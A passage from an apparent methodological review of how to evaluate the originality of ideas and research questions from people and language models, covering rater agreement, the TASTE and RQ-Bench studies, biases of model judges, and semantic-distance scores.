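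Two recent studies of longer ideas reported very different reliability for their ratings. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people with five to ten years of industry experience rated teams' creative proposals, and even the average of their ratings had a reliability of just 0.44. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), five judges reached 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness. Research proposals produced the lowest agreement in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of AI safety researchers described in the next part.

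| Work rated | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku (Kaufman and colleagues) | 10 published poets | 0.83 for the panel |
| Short stories (Ismayilzada and colleagues) | 2 graduate students with writing experience | 0.62 to 0.90, depending on the quality rated |
| The same stories | 5 non-experts per story | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| Short solutions to problems (Laverghetta and colleagues) | 72 people with science or engineering degrees | Correlation of 0.44 to 0.47 with earlier expert scores |
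| Ideas from people and models (*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*) | 5 trained judges | 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness |
| Team proposals (*Too Late to Prune*) | 4 industry professionals | 0.44 for the panel |
| Research proposals (Baig and colleagues) | 10 AI safety researchers | 53 percent on which of two is better, where chance is 50 |

These figures use different statistics and panel sizes, so we can't rank them directly. The Spearman-Brown formula makes some of them more comparable by estimating the reliability of a single rater. A single industry professional had a reliability of about 0.16, and it would take about twelve to reach 0.70. A single trained judge had a reliability of about 0.49 for novelty.

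Training probably explains part of that gap. The five judges practiced on 80 ideas for each task and met to agree on common standards, which consensual assessment forbids. Their agreement shows that people can learn to apply a shared standard, but not that independent experts would have arrived at it.

Agreement also depends on what the judges are rating. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), experts agreed more about whether a model's design followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. Judging the worth of a research question seems closer to judging appeal than to checking whether instructions were followed, so ratings of framing will probably be less reliable than ratings of execution and require more judges.

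### TASTE and the research proposals nobody agreed on

TASTE, which Anthropic published in August 2026, tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The model chooses between the proposals but doesn't write them. TASTE is relevant here mainly because Baig and colleagues had to find out when researchers agree about proposals.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 human proposals from a research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated each one, and the team added some of its own. From 45 of these questions, a system built on the same model generated 135 new proposals, three per question. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

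The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and everyone revised their scores. This let Baig and colleagues check whether a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion. The table shows how often they matched for proposals that answered the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
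|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57 percent agreement, so the gain among confident researchers probably came from the conversation and not just from combining two opinions.

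Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. For each of the remaining 92 pairs, they treated the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer.

In 74 of the pairs, the proposals answered different questions, so in many cases no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. This comparison matched the correct answer 77 percent of the time. For the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83 percent.

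Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent, the highest of the 19 models, and the lowest score was 41 percent. The margin of error is about ten points either way. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, there would have been roughly an even chance of at least one scoring 60 percent or higher. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence against luck. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were not tested.

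Models tended to favor the proposal that better answered the question, although they were instructed to ignore this. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of pairs with different questions but only 31 percent of pairs with the same question. Hiding the question improved five leading models by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs, although there were only 18 of these.

#### What the filters do to the 77 percent

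The filters kept cases in which a researcher felt sure and saw a large difference, so the 77 percent agreement rate applies to fairly easy comparisons. Two researchers comparing randomly chosen proposals would agree much less often. A model that did as well as people on TASTE might still be no help with a close decision.

The filters ignored the other researchers' opinions, so Baig and colleagues didn't simply keep the pairs on which people agreed. But they tested the filters' effect on agreement using the same data, which may have raised the estimate slightly. They think their way of drawing scores lowered it slightly.

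A few people and proposals also strongly affect the results. One researcher supplied the correct answer for 38 of the 92 pairs. Removing the four most common proposals leaves 52 pairs. On those, human agreement falls to about 70 percent and Fable 5 scores 62 percent, which narrows the gap from 17 points to 8.

#### Would more time have helped?

One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. Someone deciding how to spend four months would surely take longer and look up earlier work. The models had no web search either.

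The researchers' conversations suggest that better conditions would resolve some of their disagreements. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements. In 17 percent, somebody had misread the proposal, and in another 6 percent both researchers found the text confusing. In 9 percent, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work, which a search might have fixed. But many were the kind of disagreement that experts can have for years. Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, accounted for 23 percent, and giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality accounted for 21 percent.

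The comparison between people and models is also uneven, because only the researchers discussed the proposals. TASTE shows that models trail researchers who have talked a proposal over, but it is much weaker evidence that models trail a researcher working alone.

Low agreement among raters can make two sources look tied when one is better. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare proposals from the team's system with paraphrased human proposals. Each source won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the tie could have come from noisy ratings.

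### Do framing and execution scores measure two things?

A judge who admires a project's execution may, without realizing it, also rate its question more highly. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences ratings of others. If a judge gives a project 8 for its question and 8 for its execution, the judge may have noticed two strengths, or the execution may have raised the score for the question. This is a serious problem for any attempt to measure framing from finished work, because a model that executes well could get credit for questions it chose badly.

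This may have affected the originality ratings in the art-school study. Their reliability was 0.69, so they should not have correlated above √0.69, or about 0.83, with anything else, yet they correlated at 0.90 with overall value. The formula for the cap assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, but the same five judges gave both, and a judge who happened to like a drawing could have raised its score on each. Chance may also have played a part in such a small sample.

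#### The multitrait-multimethod check

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to investigate this in 1959. An evaluator measures at least two qualities (the traits) in at least two ways (the methods) and compares all the correlations. The methods can be different judges. In this invented example, two separate panels each rate the framing and the execution of the same projects:

| | Panel A: framing | Panel A: execution | Panel B: framing |
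|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel A: execution** | 0.60 | | |
| **Panel B: framing** | 0.55 | 0.30 | |
| **Panel B: execution** | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The check has three parts:

- The panels should agree about the same quality. They do, at 0.55 for framing and 0.58 for execution.
- That agreement should be stronger than the correlation between one panel's framing scores and the other's execution scores. It is, since those correlations are 0.30 and 0.28.
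- It should also be stronger than the correlation between the two qualities within one panel. Here the ratings fail, because those correlations are 0.60 and 0.62.

Framing and execution are partly distinct in this example, because otherwise the ratings would have failed the second part too. But the two scores are about twice as closely related when they come from the same panel, as a halo effect would produce. An evaluator with only Panel A's ratings could not tell how much of the 0.60 reflected a real relationship between framing and execution.

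Xiao and colleagues ran this check on expert ratings of model-written summaries. Three experts rated each summary for coherence, relevance and two other qualities. Coherence ratings from different experts correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but each expert's own coherence and relevance ratings correlated almost as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the experts were rating the same underlying quality in both cases.

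In their table, one expert's coherence ratings correlated with another's relevance ratings at 0.56 to 0.74, about as strongly as when both sets came from the same expert. So the main reason for the correlation can't be a halo effect, in which an expert's own impression of a summary influences both ratings. Either coherent summaries also tended to be relevant, or all three experts confused the two qualities in the same way.

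Researchers have applied the check to models in other areas. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used it on the traits that models attribute to themselves, and *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used it on the personalities of simulated users. In the second study, 68 percent of 360 tests met all three conditions, and creative imagination was among the hardest traits to tell apart from the others.

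Nobody seems to have run the check on framing and execution in models' creative or scientific work. TASTE came close to collecting suitable data. Its researchers gave each proposal one score for the problem, question and intended result, and another for the approach. But both scores concern framing, since nobody carried out the proposals. The instructions also told the researchers that the two scores typically correlate, which may have encouraged them to give matching scores.

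#### Weaker evidence that judges can tell them apart

In the study by Laverghetta and colleagues, ratings of originality, cleverness, rarity and distance from everyday ideas correlated with each other at 0.45 to 0.67, so the raters didn't treat them as one quality. But every rater gave all four scores, so we can't tell how much of the correlation came from a halo effect, where a rater's overall impression influences each score.

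*A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023) compared stories by 12 models and five human writers, all describing a fight between a character from a comic novel and a pterodactyl. Creative-writing students graded the stories on ten criteria. GPT-4 scored 80 out of 100 overall and the human writers 70, but the humans scored slightly higher for creativity, with 8.0 out of 10 against 7.6. The students therefore didn't give GPT-4 the top score on every criterion, though the gap in creativity is small compared with the variation between ratings, and these models are now very old.

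Rating the question before the work begins prevents a halo effect, as long as a different panel rates the finished project. To measure the effect, an evaluator could give the same question to a strong and a weak executor, then have different judges rate the question after seeing each finished project. If the question scores higher when the work is better, the difference is the halo effect. The crossed design already produces suitable projects, so this test would mainly require more judges.

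### When judges think a machine wrote it

A judge's beliefs about the author can also affect a score. Shahhosseini and colleagues cite research in which people rated content lower once they knew a machine had produced it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines the same kind of bias in how people and models judge literary style.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) has a good design for measuring how source labels affect ratings. It used 200 ideas from people and 200 from models imitating those people. Some raters knew whether the ideas they rated came from people or from AI, while others knew only that the ideas came from a mixture of both. Suppose human ideas score 0.1 points higher than AI ideas when raters don't know the source, and 0.4 points higher when they do. The labels would then account for 0.3 points of the 0.4-point difference.

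Removing the labels isn't always enough, because judges may guess which stories a model wrote. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that their experts were much better than non-experts at recognizing the models' stories. Recognizing them may not have been difficult, since the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the stories people wrote. The experts also thought less of the models' stories than the non-experts did. That could reflect better judgment or a dislike of stories they recognized as a machine's.

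After judges finish rating, evaluators can ask them to guess whether a person or a model wrote each story. If model stories score higher when judges mistake them for human work, the judges may be biased against model writing, but the better stories may also be harder to recognize as a model's.

Another option is to rewrite everything in the same style before the judges see it, as *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* did with its ideas. This suits a test of framing, because it also removes differences in the quality of the writing. It would ruin a test of fiction, where the writing is much of what the judges should rate. A rewrite may also fill in missing details of a vague idea, so somebody should check that it adds nothing.

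The rating scale can also be biased. On the scale that Baig and colleagues gave their researchers, 1 meant a typical idea from a language model and 5 meant the level of a full-time safety researcher. A model had written all the proposals, so the scale could not favor human proposals over model ones. It could still have led the researchers to give a good proposal a lower score for sounding machine-written, although the instructions warned against this.

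Baig and colleagues also describe a small trial without labels. In December 2025, they entered two AI-written proposals, which they had chosen from 40 and lightly edited, in the first selection round for the fellowship. The selectors weren't told that a model had written them, and nobody noticed. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

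## Using language models as judges of originality

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and a system that writes 4,000 ideas on a topic produces too many for any panel to rate. Many evaluators therefore use a model judge, which can rate thousands of ideas in a day and follows the same instructions each time.

In standalone scoring, the judge reads one idea at a time and scores it against a rubric. This is cheap, but the judge may give nearly everything a high mark. In pairwise comparison, it reads two ideas and picks the more original one, so it doesn't need a stable notion of what 4 out of 5 means. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, so evaluators usually compare only some of them and estimate each idea's strength from its wins and losses. The Bradley-Terry model is a common way to do this:

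probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Two ideas of equal strength each have a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison, and an idea whose strength score is 1 point higher than the other's has a 73 percent chance. The scores only rank the ideas relative to each other, so a question can rank first out of a hundred even if all hundred are dull.

### RQ-Bench

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduced RQ-Bench, which tests model judges on research questions. A research question doesn't specify a method, so the judge doesn't have to guess whether one will work. This makes RQ-Bench more relevant to framing than most benchmarks that use full proposals.

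The benchmark starts from 746 well-cited computer science papers posted between January 2025 and April 2026. For each paper, language models identified the earlier works that influenced it, its main contributions, and the gaps in the earlier works that it addressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote 1,434 questions linking those gaps to the contributions. Human checkers sampled 50 of the questions and confirmed that the papers addressed them.

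The substance of these questions comes from the papers' authors, but Gemini wrote the wording. This helps because a judge can't favor the rival questions merely for being machine-written. However, the authors' questions also benefit from hindsight, since Gemini wrote them with access to the finished paper's contributions.

Six models read the same earlier works and wrote five rival questions for each of the authors' questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored all six questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap, first one at a time and then side by side.

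GPT-5.5 did best. When the judges scored each question separately, its top question beat the authors' for non-obviousness in 44.5 percent of cases with Gemini as judge and 43.3 percent with DeepSeek, and nearly half the cases were ties. When they compared the two questions side by side, its win rate rose to 79.3 percent with Gemini and 53.3 percent with DeepSeek. For originality, the side-by-side win rates were 74.0 and 51.4 percent.

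#### Five chances against one

These win rates favor the model because they compare the highest-scoring of its five questions with a single reference. If all six questions were equally good and the judge never gave ties, one of the model's five would score highest in 5/6 of cases, or 83 percent, which is higher than either judge's win rate.

In side-by-side scores for non-obviousness, Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's questions, but only a little more than the rule alone would produce. The authors' question came first outright in 8.3 percent of cases. If all six questions were equally good, one of them would come first outright six times as often, or in about half of cases. In the other half, at least two questions would tie for first, and the authors' question would be among them at least a third of the time. It would therefore tie in at least 17 percent of all cases, but it tied in only 12.4 percent.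 DeepSeek's results (53 percent wins for GPT-5.5, 39 percent ties and 8 percent losses) are compatible with six equally good questions.

The better evidence comes from two human experts. For 50 items, they compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best question, using the same rubric for non-obviousness and without knowing the source of either.

| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
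|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The best-of-five rule can't explain the experts' preference, because it favors GPT-5.5. But the second expert's margin was only 28 items to 19, which could easily be chance, so the result depends heavily on the first expert. The experts also agreed only weakly about individual items. From the published counts, Cohen's kappa is about 0.21 between the two experts, 0.09 between the two judges, and 0.03 to 0.06 between an expert and a judge, so a judge's verdict on an item is almost no help in predicting either expert's.

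The experts' knowledge of their field may explain part of the disagreement. The judges were told to compare each question only with the supplied papers and to ignore the wider field. A question can be absent from two or three papers and still be obvious to anyone who works on the subject. The experts had the same rubric but could hardly set aside what they knew, and they may even have recognized some of the authors' questions from well-known papers.

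#### Narrow questions

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the papers it had read. The model judges could recognize this narrowness, but didn't treat it as a lack of novelty. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked them how much each question depended on its source papers, Gemini found the authors' question less dependent for 82 percent of the 50 items and DeepSeek for 90 percent. The same held across the whole benchmark, even though GPT-5.5 again had five chances to win.

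A second experiment suggests that Gemini may have given narrower questions higher originality scores. When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt for writing questions, Gemini's questions became about as broad as the authors'. The average originality score Gemini gave its own questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90. The rubric may be partly responsible, since it gives full marks to any framing that is missing from the supplied papers, and a very specific variation on a paper's method can qualify. Narrowness doesn't fully explain the experts' choices, though, because they still preferred the authors' questions to the broader ones in 62 and 56 percent of cases.

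### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tested how misleading it can be to check one judge by whether a second agrees with it. The seven raters were five models, a professional annotation team and a non-expert who had led work on one of the systems under test. Each rater labeled 90 items from a test of astronomy questions. Each item paired a question with abstracts of later papers, and the rater decided whether those papers had answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it independently or ignored it.

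The two human raters agreed at a kappa of only 0.17. The models agreed with the professional team at 0.17 to 0.26, and with the non-expert at 0.10 or less. But the two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other at 0.60 and gave the same label to 67 of the 90 items. An evaluator who compared only those two models would think the labels far more reliable than the human ratings suggest.

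These labels describe what later researchers did with a question rather than how original it was. One of the human raters was not an expert, so the study also can't show that two astronomers would disagree this much. Mao concludes that the labels were too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

Models can agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They learn from much of the same text, and they may share a tendency such as avoiding strong labels. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo agreed at 0.71, but each used the label "answered" at most four times in 90 items, while GPT-4.1 used it 25 times. Averaging across more judges doesn't remove the errors they share.

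Mao also tested GPT-4.1, the study's main judge, by giving it papers retrieved for a different question. It then said that later work had taken up 20 percent of the questions, down from 74 percent with the correct papers. Its verdicts clearly depended on the evidence, but it still sometimes accepted irrelevant papers. In another test, Mao replaced the names of the labels with neutral codes but kept their definitions. Agreement with the original labels was 0.57, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 when Mao reran the original prompt.

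### Style and self-preference

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to score its own writing, or writing like it, higher than people would. It is hard to separate from a preference for long, detailed answers, because models tend to write those.

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* tried to separate the two using 4,813 alternative uses for a shoe and a fork, collected from 81 students and 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o. The researchers split the students into more and less original halves. Human raters placed ChatGPT's answers between the two halves. ChatGPT-4o itself placed them above both, as did OCSAI and CLAUS, two models trained to predict human originality ratings.

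The researchers then reduced every answer to its core idea, so that "a herb planter, with drainage holes punched through the sole" would become "a herb planter". ChatGPT-4o's average rating of its own answers fell from 3.49 to 2.06, while its average for the more original students was 2.78. CLAUS also rated those students' answers highest, as did OCSAI, though by a margin that just missed statistical significance.

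This reversal is smaller than it looks, because each rater's own scores determined which half of the students counted as more original, which gave that half an advantage. If we average the two halves, OCSAI still rates ChatGPT's core ideas above the students' (2.77 against about 2.63), CLAUS rates them equally, and ChatGPT-4o rates the students' higher. Extra detail clearly raised the scores of ChatGPT's answers, but the study doesn't show whose ideas were more original. Human raters never scored the shortened answers, so we don't know how much the extra detail would affect human ratings.

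The result is also evidence against the simplest explanation of self-preference, which is that a model recognizes its own writing. CLAUS showed the same initial preference even though it belongs to a different model family from ChatGPT.

In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban gave a modified Alternate Uses Task to seven models and 30 people, then rewrote the models' answers to be less wordy while keeping the core ideas. Four automatic tools, including OCSAI and CLAUS, scored both versions. After the rewriting, the models' median originality advantage over people fell from 1.46 to 0.80 standard deviations, so wording accounted for almost half of it. The rest could reflect better ideas or style that the rewriting didn't remove. Human ratings of the reworded answers would help decide between these explanations.

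A similar bias appears when models judge stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compares 100 human-written stories from an online forum with 100 by recent models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and one open-source model rated the stories from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. For novelty, the readers gave the models' stories an average of 3.18 and the human stories 3.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The model judge gave the models' stories 4.90 and the human stories 4.20.

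The judge also gave every model-written story a perfect 5 for originality and for creativity, so its scores can't be used to tell good ones from bad. Its scores for human stories varied more but still agreed poorly with the readers' scores. The rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, which fits the evidence that judges respond to detail. Seven automatic measures of the text also correlated only weakly with the readers' ratings. Disagreement among readers would lower all these correlations, but it would not explain why the judge favored the models on novelty.

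### Judging research proposals

In TASTE, the best model matched an experienced researcher's choice between research proposals only 60 percent of the time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *Ideation Arena*, in which 105 computer science researchers made over 6,000 blind pairwise comparisons of proposals by models and model-based systems. Fourteen model judges then compared the same pairs. They matched the researchers' choices 59.5 to 72.6 percent of the time for overall quality and 60.0 to 68.5 percent for novelty, where guessing would score about 51 percent.

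Chen and colleagues conclude that model judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences. But the experts agreed with each other only 56.8 percent of the time on overall quality and 54.4 percent on novelty. Every model judge scored higher than this at predicting an expert's choice, though the comparison is unreliable because the agreement figures cover only the pairs that several experts had rated. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6 for the experts, which would normally indicate much closer agreement than 57 percent. The judges' accuracy is hard to interpret until it is clear how closely the experts agreed.

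The study provides useful checks on order and length. Reversing the order of the proposals barely changed the overall rankings, with a correlation of 0.94, although individual verdicts can flip even when the overall ranking is stable. When two systems were about equally strong, the judges chose the longer proposal in 51 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the quality rated. The researchers chose the longer one in 53 to 59 percent of cases, so a preference for length is not unique to models. Models wrote all the proposals, so the study can't detect a bias against human ideas.

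*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can spot methodological flaws in a proposal. Soundness differs from originality, but the benchmark shows how much a verdict can depend on the prompt. It contains 1,099 proposals extracted from conference submissions without their results, each labeled sound or weak according to the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers gave the full paper.

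| Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Strict: reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

On average across 12 models, the strict prompt made the models reject far more proposals but did not make them better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. GPT-5.4 was the most extreme case. It did fairly well under the standard prompt but rejected every proposal under the strict one.

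The reviewers had seen results the models had not, which could make the comparison unfair. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers label 327 of the proposals using only the text the models saw. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals these researchers considered weak. An approval rate is therefore weak evidence of the quality of a batch of ideas unless we also know how often the same judge, with the same prompt, approves bad ones.

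### How models make new questions sound old

So far, the judges have mostly overrated the originality of ideas from models. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that models can also underrate the originality of a research question when researchers ask whether anyone has already studied it.

Zyskind took 40 questions from papers accepted by a 2026 conference that appeared after the models' training. The models could search earlier literature but not see the paper that answered the question. Each model gave an ordinary answer and, in a separate session with the same papers, a yes-or-no judgment of whether the question had been studied. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers. The gap between these two rates was 30 to 90 percentage points for all six leading systems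 in the study.

Most of the unclear answers described the question as partly studied. For example, GPT-6 Sol replied to one open question, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." It separately judged that nobody had studied the question.

A model that always answered no would be right about all 40 of these questions, so Zyskind also tested a mix of studied and open questions. The six systems' judgments were 89 to 99 percent accurate, with both kinds weighted equally. Their ordinary answers were also clear when a question had been studied and they had the relevant paper, so the problem was specific to open questions.

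Some of this hedging could be good advice, since researchers need to know about closely related work, but the answers often exaggerated how close that work was. Across the 40 questions, the models described a cited paper as nearly or fully answering the question 43 times. GPT-6 Astra checked these descriptions independently and rejected 34 of them. The models that gave the answers also rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately. In another set of open questions, replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic reduced hedging from 61 to 33 percent. Models classified the answers and did the checking, so human readers might judge some cases differently.

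More capable models made more accurate judgments but had larger gaps, so they did not necessarily give clearer answers. Across 22 models that read the same papers, a general measure of capability correlated at 0.81 with the size of the gap. Zyskind largely closed the gap by building answers from the model's separate judgment and its checks of the cited papers. This raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8 to 95 percent.

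#### Overrating and understating the same idea

The two errors are compatible because the models were doing different tasks. The judges in RQ-Bench looked for anything missing from a few supplied papers, and a narrow variation on one of those papers has plenty of new detail. A model asked whether a question has been studied looks for the closest paper and describes their overlap. The same narrow variation could score 3 out of 3 for originality in the first task and be judged "partly studied" in the second. Neither answer shows whether the difference from earlier work matters, which is what an expert would want to know.

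The form of answer requested from the model also matters. Zyskind gave six models pairs of similar questions, one studied and one open, and withheld the paper that answered the studied one. When the models estimated whether somebody had studied a question, they ranked the two kinds correctly 84 percent of the time. When they graded novelty on a five-point scale, they ranked them correctly only 52 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). A grade combines several considerations, so a specific factual question is probably more useful when the evaluator needs a fact.

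A language model can also judge a published idea unoriginal because it remembers the paper that proposed it. Zyskind asked the six systems about ideas from conference submissions in 2022 and 2023. They described as already studied 58 percent of the ideas that reviewers had graded most novel and 28 percent of those graded least novel. The likely reason is that the models remembered the submissions themselves, since a recognition check flagged 72 percent of the most novel ideas and 33 percent of the least novel.

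A language model judge may mistake unfamiliarity for originality. This risk is serious when an evaluator compares new model ideas with published human ones. The judge may score a human idea too low because the paper was in its training data, and a model's idea too high because it contains unfamiliar detail. Both errors would favor the model.

### How to validate a model judge

Suppose an evaluator wants a model to judge research questions about drug-resistant bacteria in hospitals. The judge should pass the following tests before anyone relies on its scores.

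1. **Measure human agreement.** At least two specialists should independently rate the same questions, some from people and some from models. If they barely agree, the evaluator should change the scale before testing any judge. Mao recommends fewer labels, with conditions that raters can check. "Has anyone tested whether disinfectant keeps resistance genes common?" is easier to agree on than "How novel is this?"

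2. **Compare the judge with the specialists.** The evaluator should use the same items and the same statistic as in the first step. A good judge agrees with each specialist about as well as they agree with each other. Human and model questions also need separate results, because a judge can rank questions well within each group and still favor one group. In the story study, the judge's gap in novelty was 0.70 points and the readers' was 0.15, so the judge added 0.55 points to the models' advantage.

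3. **Reverse the order.** The judge should see every pair both ways round. The evaluator should report how many verdicts change and count those pairs as ties.

4. **Change the length and wording.** An editor can write a short and a long version of each question, and a specialist can check that the idea is the same in both. The score should hardly move. It is also worth rewording the judge's own instructions, because a ranking that changes with them is not dependable.

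5. **Supply the wrong evidence.** If the judge compares questions with earlier papers, the evaluator should sometimes give it papers about an unrelated subject. A judge that still finds close matches is not using the evidence properly.

6. **Test on a held-out sample.** People tend to adjust a judge's prompt until it agrees with the ratings they have, so some rated questions must stay unused until the prompt is final. They should include topics and model families that played no part in the adjustments. With 50 questions, the margin of error on an agreement rate near 50 percent is about 14 points either way, and with 400 it is about 5. The evaluator needs a fresh sample whenever the judge changes, and also when a new model's writing differs noticeably from the writing in the original test.

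## Scoring originality by computer

A model judge reads the idea it scores, but many automatic scores come from simpler formulas that count answers, match phrases or measure distances between words. These formulas take little compute and give the same result every time, but they are useful for testing framing only if they can tell a new framing from a new wording of an old one.

### Rarity within a sample

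The simplest formula scores an answer by how few others in the sample share its idea:

rarity = 1 − (answers with the same idea / all answers)

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", 50 from each of 15 models. Claude Fable 5 then labeled what each answer compared time to. A comparison's rarity is the share of answers that don't use it. Since 604 answers compared time to a river and 22 to a glacier, the river has a rarity of 0.19 and the glacier 0.97.

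A score based on rarity doesn't measure a metaphor's value, and it depends heavily on the sample. Here, 123 of the 750 answers used "Time is a pickpocket", though it may seem fresh to someone who reads it once. It might be rarer or more common among metaphors written by people. The score also depends on the counting rule. In this sample, 132 answers offered several metaphors instead of choosing one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists, so an evaluator has to decide whether a model deserves credit for a rare metaphor that it listed but didn't choose.

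Rarity scores can separate framing from wording only because someone has already grouped the responses by framing. If the labeler puts "time flows like a stream" in the same group as "time is a river", the new wording doesn't raise the score. Research questions are harder to group than metaphors. Specialists might disagree about whether "Does disinfectant keep resistance genes common?" and "Do cleaning products favor resistant bacteria?" are the same question.

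### Semantic distance

Semantic distance needs no labeler. A computer represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on how people use the word in a large body of text. The cosine similarity of two words is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The Divergent Association Task turns the similarities between the nouns in a list into a score:

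score = 100 × average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of words

Suppose a list has only three words, with pairwise similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The distances are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8, so the score is 80. The real test uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs.

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96 percent of people on this test. But a list of words chosen at random can also score well. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) compared models with 500 lists of random nouns drawn from a dictionary database, and no model family tested beat the average random list at any temperature. The study used a newer embedding than the original test does, partly because the original one tends to inflate the scores of rare words. The newest models it tested were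 from 2025.

The algorithm by Schapiro and colleagues does even better than random choice. It starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average similarity to those already chosen. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, while 55 language models averaged 81.1. These figures are directly comparable because each averages results from three embeddings. The human average of 78.4 uses only the original embedding, so the comparison with people is approximate.

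A list of nouns isn't a proposal, so this score can't show whether a model has found a new framing. An evaluator can instead calculate the distance between whole sentences, but a sentence's embedding reflects its topic and wording as well as its central idea. Two opposite hypotheses about hospital cleaning may have similar embeddings because they share nearly all their words.

### Adding a cue word

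Nakajima and colleagues wanted to stop random words from scoring well, so they designed a conditional version of the task. The model receives a cue word and must name ten nouns that differ from each other but are all associated with the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The test measures relevance as follows:

relevance = average of 100 × (1 + cosine similarity between the cue and each word)

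A model qualifies for a score if its lists are significantly more relevant than random words. Its score is then the average distance between its words, calculated as in the original task. Every model qualified across 539 cues. Smaller models generally scored higher, while larger ones gave more relevant but less varied words. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions and behave safely makes their answers more predictable, but they didn't test this.

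The ranking also depends on the scoring rule and the choice of embedding. Once a model meets the minimum relevance, further relevance does not raise its score, so models that move further from the cue have an advantage. When Nakajima and colleagues plotted relevance against distance, the best trade-offs included both small and large models. A score that gave more weight to relevance could have favored the large ones. Three embeddings ranked the models similarly, but a fourth produced a ranking with no significant relation to the others.

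The cue rules out random lists, but the answer is still a list of words. The task tests whether a model can range widely within a topic. This ability may help a model find a framing, but the task doesn't require one.

### Overlap with existing text

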